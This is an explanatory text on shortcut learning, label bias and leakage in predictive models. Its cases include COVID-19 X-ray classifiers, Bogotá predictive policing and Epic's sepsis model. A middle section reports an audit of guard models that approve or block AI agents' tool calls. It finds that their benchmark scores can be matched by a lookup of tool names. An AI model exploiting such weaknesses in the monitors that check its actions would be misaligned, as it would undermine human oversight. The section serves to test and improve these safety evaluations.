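Reviews also raised the AUROC by 0.07 for supervisors without a food safety certificate, even though customers cannot see that violation. The gain was as large as the one for cold food kept too warm. The words that best signalled a missing certificate included "driver", "groupon" and "delivery". These words may be common in reviews of a type of business that often lacks certificates. If so, they could stop predicting the violation when the restaurant trade changes.

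The New York study also does not overturn the Seattle result. Farronato and Zervas wanted to know what diners could learn from reviews, so they compared reviews with the posted letter grade. Altenburger and Ho compared them with the health department's inspection history, which is the relevant comparison for deciding where to send inspectors. About 40% of New York inspections in 2016 had no recent reviews to use.

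### Two sources and one answer

The office in the factory example matched the label in 95% of the records. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built collections of chest X-rays in which the source of an image matched the label every time. They took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so anything that identified the source also revealed whether the patient was infected.

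In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind to find out what the models had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, most of them copied from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital as the uninfected cases. The second was meant to be fairer because both groups came from the same region of Spain. It contained 1,596 X-rays of infected patients from several hospitals and 96,270 others from one hospital in Valencia.

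Models trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on the first, so choosing hospitals from one region had not solved the problem.

The drop remained when two other possible causes were checked. The models might have been too complex, but simpler ones showed the same drop. The patients in scientific papers might also have had more visible disease than those in Spain, which would have made the Spanish test harder. The drop remained even when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

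X-rays carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped the markers between two images, one from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected patient. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect.

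Some of the cues worked in both datasets, which is worrying for anyone who relies on external validation. Patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the images of infected people, in Spain as well as in the first dataset. The models could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which helps with the prediction wherever one sex is infected more often. Part of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts. Because the models had already lost half of their performance there, DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the original performance reflected real signs of disease. They did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from signs of disease and how much from shortcuts.

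Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team examined hundreds of models and found that changing the data made far more difference than changing a model's design. A later study by other researchers, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the data using models that could each respond to only one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. These models could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals.

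One of those three was BIMCV, the Spanish project that had supplied DeGrave and colleagues with their images of infected patients. They had combined these with images of uninfected patients from a different collection, and that pairing alone created a shortcut. A developer cannot declare a set of images permanently safe, because whether a mark predicts the label depends on which other images they add.

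### Links that are real and still mislead

The COVID-19 datasets were assembled in a hurry from whatever was available.

Similar problems have turned up in cancer research, where researchers have had longer to build predictors. Some cancer treatments depend on biomarkers, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, that normally require a separate molecular test. Several groups have trained models to predict these biomarkers from only the microscope images of tumour slices that pathologists examine, which would be faster and cheaper.

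A team led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas tested leading models of this kind on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), the models often had high overall accuracy but were substantially less accurate within narrower groups of patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancer.

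Mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model that has learned to recognise MSI can therefore predict many BRAF mutations without detecting any effect of the mutation itself. Recognising MSI no longer helps if the test includes only tumours with MSI, because every tumour has it.

Unlike the markers on the X-rays, which reflect how someone collected the images, this link comes from the biology of the disease. It could hold at many hospitals, and a model that relied on it could pass external validation at all of them. The model would still tend to be wrong about patients who have one biomarker without the other, and a doctor choosing a treatment needs the right answer for them too.

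The Warwick team also compared the models with tumour grade, a rating pathologists already assign for how abnormal the cells look. For some biomarkers, grade alone gave an accuracy of around 75%, and the models reached just over 80%. Most of the models' score could therefore come from recognising the grade, although 80% on its own would look like evidence that a model can read a tumour's genetics from a picture. Pathologists had already recorded the grade, much as Seattle's health department already had a better predictor than Yelp in its own files.

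## Predictors that learn who reports and who is already suspected

Police forces and inspectorates train predictors on the crimes that victims report and the accidents that employers file. These records are proxy labels for the crimes and accidents that really happen. Developers of a cancer model can train it on the true label, because a molecular test can settle whether a tumour carries a BRAF mutation, but police forces and inspectorates rarely have such a test. If the reporting rate, the share of true events that enter the records, differs between places, a predictor can score well by learning where people are more likely to report.

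A similar problem can affect a predictor's inputs. Hospital records include many tests and prescriptions that doctors ordered because they already suspected a disease. A model can learn to predict the disease from those orders, so its warnings can repeat what the doctors already suspected.

### Two groups with different reporting rates

Imagine two groups of 1,000 workplaces each. Workers in Group A report most hazards, perhaps because they have a strong union, and workers in Group B report few:

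| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a serious hazard | 100 | 200 |
| Share of hazards reported | 80% | 20% |
| Hazards in the records | 80 | 40 |

Group B is twice as dangerous as Group A, but a predictor trained on the records will learn the opposite. Suppose it ranks every site in A above every site in B. Its AUROC is the share of hazardous-safe pairs in which it ranks the hazardous site higher, with ties counting as half. The records give 120 × 1,880 = 225,600 pairs. The predictor gets 76,800 right and 36,800 wrong, and the other 112,000 are ties within a group, so its AUROC is 0.59. The true hazards give 510,000 pairs, with 80,000 right, 180,000 wrong and 250,000 tied. Its true AUROC is therefore 0.40, which is worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

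A predictor that ranked B above A would score 0.60 on the true hazards but 0.41 on the records, so a developer who compared the two predictors on the benchmark would choose the wrong one. External validation on records from a region with the same reporting habits would lead to the same choice. An inspectorate that can make 200 visits would find about 20 hazards by visiting random sites in A and about 40 by visiting random sites in B.

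The ranking is reversed because of label bias, which in this example comes from the difference in reporting rates. If workers everywhere reported half of all hazards, the records would show 50 in A and 100 in B, so the predicted probabilities would be too low but the order would be right. An inspectorate that knew both reporting rates could correct the bias by dividing 80 by 0.8 and 40 by 0.2, though this correction is much less effective in a real city.

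### Reported crime in Bogotá

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will concentrate, and send patrols to these "hot spots". Early critics focused on models trained on arrests. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so such a model can keep sending them back to the same streets. PredPol, a large American vendor, answered that it did not use arrests or drug offences. The makers of HunchLab, another system, said their crime data came from victims' reports.

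Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined whether relying on victims' reports solves the problem. Nobody has a complete list of a city's crimes, so they simulated one using a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, with figures for each of the city's 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and between 13% and 33% of those victims had told the police. They generated six years of crimes to match the survey, then made a second dataset by keeping only the number of crimes that victims in each district would have reported.

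They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Both models were the type PredPol has described, which borrows from earthquake research the idea that one event makes others nearby more likely for a while. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime, about 6% of the city. The models closely resembled the process that had generated the crimes, so little of the error could have come from a poor choice of model.

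The model trained on all crimes selected about the right number of hot spots in every district, but the model trained on reported crimes did not. In Usaquén, which had the highest share of residents who were victims (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%), it selected only 20.4% as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where fewer residents were victims (13%) but the reporting rate was 28%, it selected 126.1% as many. The survey's rates imply about 2.3 reporting victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, so Kennedy ranks higher in the records although Usaquén had the higher rate of victims. The records reversed the order of Groups A and B in the same way.

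The researchers also looked at how much actual crime a square needed before the model flagged it. When they trained the model on all crimes, this threshold was similar in every district that regularly had hot spots. When they trained it on reported crimes, the threshold in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report, was 2.7 times as high as in Kennedy. A much simpler model, which averaged each square's recent crime counts, had similar errors, so the problem came from the labels and not from one type of model.

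Akpinar and colleagues then tried to fix this by dividing each square's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. After this adjustment, most districts got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. In Engativá, the adjustment moved the level of true crime needed for a flag further from the correct level.

Dividing by a district's reporting rate scales the predictions for all its squares equally, so it cannot change their order, which depends partly on luck. Suppose two squares in Usaquén have ten crimes each. At a reporting rate of 13%, there is about a one in four chance that the police hear of none of the crimes in a given square. If victims report three crimes in one square and none in the other, dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 23 and 0. Districts with the lowest reporting rates get the largest correction and also have the least reliable counts.

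A full repair would need a reporting rate for each square, which would mean surveying hundreds of small areas separately. Existing surveys also tend to record where victims live, which may not be where the crimes took place. In the simulation, every crime in a district had the same chance of being reported. In a real city that chance probably varies from street to street, so the repair would work less well.

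Officials also cannot safely guess the direction of the bias. The survey showed no clear link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate, and Usaquén, where reporting was low, is one of the wealthiest districts in Bogotá. Reporting also varies by type of crime. In the United States in 2018, victims reported 63% of robberies and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. A model that predicts "crime" from reports will therefore give too little weight to places where sexual assault is common.

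These results come from a simulation of one city, and it left out the effects of the patrols, which could deter crime or change how often people report it. The sizes of the errors may well differ elsewhere. The basic problem arises wherever reporting rates vary enough between places, and Akpinar and colleagues consider such variation common.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

When a model is trained on a biased proxy for the true outcome, adding an input can improve its predictions of the proxy but worsen its predictions of the outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers therefore risk making a model worse when they give it every input they have, which they often do because they expect it to use the helpful inputs and ignore the rest.

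Their proof compares two models, each of which predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow. One uses a set of inputs X and the other uses X and an added feature Z. When a developer adds Z, the mean squared error on the true outcome changes by

G − 2C

G is the reduction in error on the proxy, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome among cases with the same X. It is positive if the predictions tend to rise with the true outcome and negative if they tend to fall as it rises. When C is zero or negative, the error on the true outcome grows by at least as much as the error on the proxy falls.

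A simpler rule applies if Z is a single feature that the model adds with a fixed weight. Adding Z makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among cases with the same X, Z is correlated with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

Even when the signs match, the formula implies that Z helps only if its covariance with the true outcome is more than half its covariance with the proxy. The common advice to use every input is still sound when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise.

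Arrests are a proxy for offending, and an example with invented numbers shows how a neighbourhood can mislead a model that predicts them. Two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each, and in both of them 500 people committed an offence last year. Police arrested 80% of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% in the other. Next year, 60% of last year's offenders will offend again, 20% of the other residents will offend, and the police will catch the same shares as before. These are the figures for people whom the police did not arrest last year:

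| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest | 600 | 900 |
| Offended last year | 100 (17%) | 400 (44%) |
| Will offend next year | 160 (27%) | 340 (38%) |
| Will face arrest next year | 128 (21%) | 68 (8%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour in a place where the police catch most offenders. Among people with clean records, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are therefore less likely to offend but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses only the arrest record gives these 1,500 people the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Adding the neighbourhood raises the AUROC to 0.65 for arrests and lowers it to 0.44 for offences.

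Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used real records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They trained models on actual rearrests, but had to simulate the offences because nobody knows who committed them. Including location made predictions of offending worse when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again, and better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to. The records don't show which assumption is true, so a developer can calculate location's correlation with arrest but has to make a judgment about how the police work to estimate its correlation with offending.

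Their medical example is stronger evidence, because it includes a measure of the outcome that matters. American health systems often use predicted cost to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that cost is a biased proxy for need, because Black patients have less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs and the other on only the 128 that described the patient's current health, without past costs or demographic details.

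They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients. The data were an artificial version of real records, made to protect patients' privacy, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Past costs did harm here because developers train such models to predict cost, so the result does not mean that past costs are always a bad input.

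The researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample. Even a sample too small to train a model can show which inputs to leave out. An inspectorate could collect such a sample by visiting randomly chosen sites and recording every hazard, whether or not anyone had reported it.

### The timing of laboratory tests

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much a hospital's records reveal about what doctors were thinking. The study covered 272 types of laboratory test and all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For each type of test, it compared two ways of predicting whether a patient would be alive three years later. One used the test result, and the other used only the timing, meaning the hour and day of the order and the time since the previous test of the same type.

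For 174 tests, the timing or the result improved predictions of survival beyond what the patient's age, sex and race provided, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. Whether a doctor ordered the test at all, regardless of the result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For most of these 233, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For 22, including cholesterol tests, they were less likely to die, because doctors order those tests at routine check-ups.

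The white blood cell count shows how strong the effect can be. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., but 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high one. Doctors mostly see very sick patients at 4 a.m., so a test ordered then is a sign of serious illness even when the result is normal. Many of the early tests came from inpatients, but that explained only part of the difference.

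Agniel and colleagues examined one type of test at a time, so they did not measure how much timing would add to a model that already used dozens of results. Their figures do show that a model trained on hospital records can predict well by learning when doctors worry. Researchers, too, can mistake the effects of staff decisions for biology. The 2024 review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that at first looked biological but later turned out to arise at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

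### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, a medical records software company, released a model that regularly gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each one, they took the highest score the model had given up to a certain moment, and then moved that moment earlier. As a sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis, they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such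 an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The last two columns use the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of 6:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, so an alert that was right 5% of the time gave doctors no new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this performance as no better than a coin toss. The AUROC of 0.87 is accurate for the whole stay, but many of the scores used to calculate it came too late to warn anyone.

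This is a case of leakage. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The study supports this, but the drop may also be due to having less information about the patient earlier in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first sign of recognition and 79 when patients met the criteria.

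To separate these explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. When they excluded model scores given after recognition, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the simple model's AUROC fell by 0.09 without any use of doctors' orders, the extra 0.06 drop for Epic's model is a better estimate than the full 0.15 of how much its performance depended on doctors' suspicion. Whichever explanation matters more, the scores could not have given doctors at this hospital a useful early warning.

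### Epic's reply and the newer model

Epic did not dispute these figures in its statement to Becker's Hospital Review, but cited other organisations that had used the same model in different ways. They had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without more antibiotic use. According to TechTarget, Epic had said of an earlier study that doctors will recognize many septic patients anyway, and that the model is meant to find those they might miss. An average over all patients could hide a benefit to that smaller group.

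Reducing deaths matters more than any AUROC, but the evidence that sepsis alerts do so is weak. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Cull and colleagues that reported a 44% reduction in deaths. The study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, and identified sepsis from billing codes. Alerts can lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which can lower the death rate even if the alerts save nobody. For example, if 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and the hospital later also records 60 mild cases with two deaths, the death rate falls from 20% to 14%. Kamran and colleagues cite an evaluation by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in how soon patients received antibiotics.

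Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Its AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order were used, the range was 0.80 to 0.90, with 0.80 at the University of Michigan, where the first version had failed.

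Dutta and colleagues evaluated the second version on 198,494 encounters in and around Boston, with the scores hidden from doctors so that the scores could not affect treatment. The AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when the researchers used only scores from before antibiotic or culture orders, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. A different measure, which gives more weight to correct alarms, rose under the lactate restriction, so part of the fall in AUROC may reflect a change in which patients remained in the comparison.

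These results are good evidence that the second version does much more than repeat what doctors already suspect, but it is still far from a reliable alarm. In Wong and colleagues' study, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The researchers also had to leave out up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

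The result also depends on whether one evaluates each patient or each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

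The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, and it compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. Dutta and colleagues found a much higher AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, but their model was trained locally and their method differed somewhat, so it is hard to say how much the local training helped.

As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model and more than 100 were still using the original. Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed studies published up to that month and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model, according to TechTarget.

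The definition of sepsis creates a further problem for even the best of these results. The most common research definition, which Epic also used to train the second version, requires a suspected infection, which researchers identify by checking whether doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore counts as not having it, and if the model flags that patient, the benchmark records a false alarm.

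Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study includes no sepsis cases that went untreated. Removing scores given after a doctor's order prevents leakage, but the label still depends on doctors' suspicions. Epic says the model is meant to find patients whom doctors would miss, and a study that uses this label cannot fully test whether it does.

### When suspicion is a legitimate input

Developers need not always remove signs of suspicion. Agniel and colleagues argue that patterns in how doctors order tests are informative, and that models can improve by using them explicitly. A doctor who orders a blood test at 4 a.m. may have noticed something that no measurement in the record captures.

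Whether a model should use that order depends first on when someone needs the prediction. A hospital manager estimating tonight's demand for intensive care beds can use every order that doctors have already written, but an alert meant to prompt the first antibiotic has to come before any antibiotic is prescribed, so it cannot rely on that prescription.

A score's usefulness also depends on who receives it. If a ward doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks ill, and the order raises the patient's score, that doctor learns nothing new from the increase. The same score could be useful to a night team responsible for 300 patients they have never met. A study can therefore find that a model adds nothing to the treating doctor's judgment, even though it may still help a colleague decide whom to visit first.

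The ordering habits must also stay reasonably stable. If a hospital begins to test every new patient's lactate, an order for the test no longer indicates that a clinician is worried. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. A model trained on records from before the incentives would have made misleading predictions from the later ones.

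Developers can report how much of a model's performance comes from these habits. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does this for a model that predicts complications from blood tests. Doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem, so the study separately measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to the model's performance. A hospital can then judge whether its own doctors order tests in a similar way.

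Suspicion is hardest to use safely as an input when it also helps determine the label. Suppose an inspectorate visits factories mainly after workers complain, and trains a predictor on the violations its inspectors find. Complaints are a sensible input, since workers often know about hazards first. But inspectors rarely visit factories without complaints, so the records show few violations there, and the predictor learns to treat a lack of complaints as a sign of safety. When the predictor is tested on these records, complaints will look like an excellent input even if workers at the most dangerous factories are afraid to complain. The inspectorate can find out whether it is missing hazards this way only by visiting some factories that nobody has complained about.

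## Testing for shortcuts from the outside

A hospital or inspectorate that buys a predictor often cannot examine the model, but it can run the model on cases it chooses. Several tests for shortcuts need only data and the model's outputs. Some of these tests give evidence only about the benchmark, not the model, so a tester has to know what each one can establish.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, sort the evidence into three levels:

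1. The suspected cue predicts the labels.
2. The predictor's outputs go with the cue.
3. Changing only the cue changes the output.

At the first level, a tester learns that a shortcut is available, but the predictor may not use it. At the second, the predictor may be responding to the cue or to something that accompanies it. The third level distinguishes between these two possibilities, but someone still has to judge whether the predictor should respond to the cue.

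The researchers used the three levels to audit guards, which are models that check the actions of AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a function that sends an email or makes a payment. Before each tool call, the guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call, then approves or blocks the call. The audit used two benchmarks of recorded steps, AgentDojo-Traj and AgentHarm-Traj.

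### A poor model that gets only the cue

The easiest test is to train a limited model on only the suspected cue. For AgentDojo-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that recorded, for each tool name, whether most of its calls in the training data were unsafe. The table used no other information about the call or the user's request, and still reached an F1 score of 0.901. A guard with a similar score on that benchmark may have learned little more than which tools appear in attacks.

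On AgentHarm-Traj, a rule that calls every step unsafe, without looking at the input, gets an F1 of 0.836 because 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe. TS-Guard, a model built for this job, scored 0.902. The unsafe steps came from 72 harmful tasks with about seven steps each on average, and the safe steps came from 125 harmless tasks with fewer than two each on average. When the researchers gave every task equal weight, TS-Guard's F1 fell to 0.719, while its balanced (class-averaged) accuracy rose from 0.754 to 0.776.

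F1 fell because equal weighting cut unsafe cases from 72% to 37% of the total weight. A rule that calls every case unsafe would score only 0.54 under this weighting, and TS-Guard's lead over that rule grew from 0.07 to 0.18. The lower score is therefore better evidence that TS-Guard can tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

Developers can also use a cue-only model to decide whether to accept a dataset. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) describes such a check for collections of mammograms. A standard classifier receives four whole numbers from each file's header but not the image, and the researchers stop if it predicts the diagnosis with an AUROC above 0.60. They wrote down this threshold before running the check on one of the main datasets, and kept the classifier's default settings so that nobody could accuse them of tuning it to fail. They ran a similar check on demographic information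 but never stopped because of its result, since older patients, for example, may really have more cancer.

A dataset that passes the test may still contain other shortcuts. One that fails contains a cue that predicts the label, but a model trained on the images might not be able to detect that cue or might not use it.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found an extreme case in a popular collection of real and fake news articles, on which many published models exceed 99% accuracy. A model given only each article's subject category, and none of its text, reached an F1 of 1.000, because every real article had the category "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and every fake one had one of six others.

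The text also reveals the source, so leaving out the category does not remove the shortcut. Every real article came from the news agency Reuters, and every fake one came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma removed the category, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, and F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.926. Those words included "said" and the days of the week, which are common in agency reports, and "video" and "featured", which are common on web pages. The models were relying on a whole style of writing, so there was no single cue to remove.

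### Auditing every recorded attribute

Dataset auditing tools extend this idea to every attribute that someone has recorded about the cases. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed one for medical data, called G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. It gives each attribute two scores. The first, utility, measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

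I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The tool also corrects for chance agreement. The second score, detectability, measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. In a skin photograph, a model might predict the attribute from the disease itself, so the tool trains separate models on malignant and benign cases.

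An attribute is a likely shortcut when it scores high on both. These are some of the results for 25,331 photographs of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Age was somewhat related to the label but hard to infer from a photograph, while skin colour was easier to infer but unrelated to the label. The original image height was easy to infer even though the researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions, probably because it is a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

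To estimate how much a shortcut could reduce performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, trained models on them, and tested the models on images in which the mark pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark was about as informative as the riskiest real attributes, AUROC dropped by about 0.2. This drop is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the mark was always visible and its link to the label reversed completely.

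G-AUDIT also cannot separate a shortcut from a useful feature, since a genuine symptom should score high on both measures. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents BiasSeeker, a tool with the same limitation. It ranks the fields of network packets by how closely they track the label, and the researchers ran it on 19 datasets, some for detecting malware. It reduces hundreds of fields to a short list, which a person then has to judge. For example, the name of the server that a program contacts can be a sound way to identify an ordinary app but a poor one for malware, which can switch servers to avoid detection.

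### Holding out whole groups

Developers can hold out all cases from one place or period, rather than a random sample, to test the model on a group it has never seen.

When Demirkiran and Ernstberger held out each of AgentDojo-Traj's four domains in turn, the F1 of the tool-name table dropped from 0.901 to 0.495. Only 17.3% of the held-out steps used a tool name that appeared in another domain. The table labelled all other steps "safe" by default, so it missed all 209 unsafe ones. Among the steps with familiar tool names, it labelled only 4 of 68 safe calls correctly. A guard's score on unseen domains is therefore much harder to explain by memorised tool names.

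Verma held out groups from the news collection in two ways, by date and by subject category, and tested both a simple model that uses word frequencies and DistilBERT, a larger language model. The F1 scores were:

| Test articles | Word-frequency model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Later articles | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| Other categories | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| Other categories, with the original share of fake articles | 0.943 | 0.689 |

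Only 12% of the articles in the held-out categories were fake, compared with 46% in the random sample, and F1 depends on that share. The last row corrects for this, which removes most of the word-frequency model's drop. DistilBERT still did much worse on the held-out categories than on the random sample, and at its normal cut-off it labelled almost every article fake.

Before this test, DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the categories it was trained on. A developer choosing by that score would have picked the model that did worse on new categories, with no warning of the problem.

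Both models did well on later articles, apparently because the publishers' styles had hardly changed. Passing a group holdout is evidence only against reliance on cues that differ between the groups. Even the test on other categories was fairly lenient, since every real article in it still came from Reuters. Failing is evidence that something the model relied on had changed. But the held-out categories differed in topic, publication and date of collection, so the test could not show which difference mattered.

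The period itself can also be a cue. Survival studies often follow all patients until one fixed date, so recent patients are followed for less time and are less likely to die during the study. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) points out that a model that can detect when a scan was taken can also estimate how long the patient was followed. Using this cue would improve the model's score on a random split.

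### Validation on independently collected data

External validation can change more than a group holdout does, because other people collected the data differently. Verma tested the news models on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and no model was as accurate as a rule that called every statement true. Some of this failure may come from length, since the statements averaged 18 words and the news articles 415, but the models had still learned very little about truth that carried over to LIAR.

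A failed external validation is a good reason not to use a predictor in the new setting, whatever the cause. A pass is harder to interpret, because a shortcut may work in both settings, as DeGrave and colleagues found with COVID-19 X-ray models.

A tester can make a pass more informative by choosing a site where the suspected cue relates differently to the label, or by controlling for the cue directly. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length, recommends both testing on another dataset and testing with length controlled.

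### Only what was known at the time

External validation can also miss leakage. A tester can find it by choosing a prediction time, removing all data recorded after that time, and evaluating the predictor again, as Kamran and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's performance can benefit from information finalised after the outcome. American hospitals finalise their diagnostic billing codes only after a patient leaves or dies. Using only these codes from 422,534 hospital stays, a simple model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.976, better than published models with many more inputs. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

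The researchers then reviewed 92 studies that predicted an outcome of a hospital stay using two versions of the same public database. In 37 of them (40%), the inputs included billing codes from that same stay, although the database's documentation warns against this.

Hospital staff add the "present on admission" flag to certain diagnoses after they have assigned the codes, so the flag does not make those diagnoses safe to use as inputs. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the prediction time in advance and using the time each item was stored in the record as its timestamp. They also want papers to state when each type of input becomes available.

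Text is harder to test because the sentences in a document have no timestamps. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examined models that predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunals from documents that sometimes reveal the outcome. The researchers had a language model sort 5,000 three-word phrases by whether they disclosed the result, then measured how much the disclosing phrases raised the predictors' scores.

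If a predictor's score does not fall when the cut-off is applied, the predictor does not depend on later information, provided the timestamps are right. It may still depend on suspicions that doctors recorded earlier. If the score falls, the original figure overstated the performance users would get, but part of the fall may come from the predictor having fewer measurements.

### Outcomes nobody should be able to predict

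A negative control is a task on which the predictor should fail. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health, where the research took place, calls the accuracy surprising and says the predictions have no medical basis. According to Healthcare in Europe, Hill said a model could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

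Success on a negative control is evidence that the images contain information the researchers did not intend. It does not identify the cue or establish that a model trained to find arthritis uses the same one. The control label may also be related to anatomy. If men and women drink different amounts of beer, for example, a model could predict beer drinking better than chance by recognising a patient's sex from the bones.

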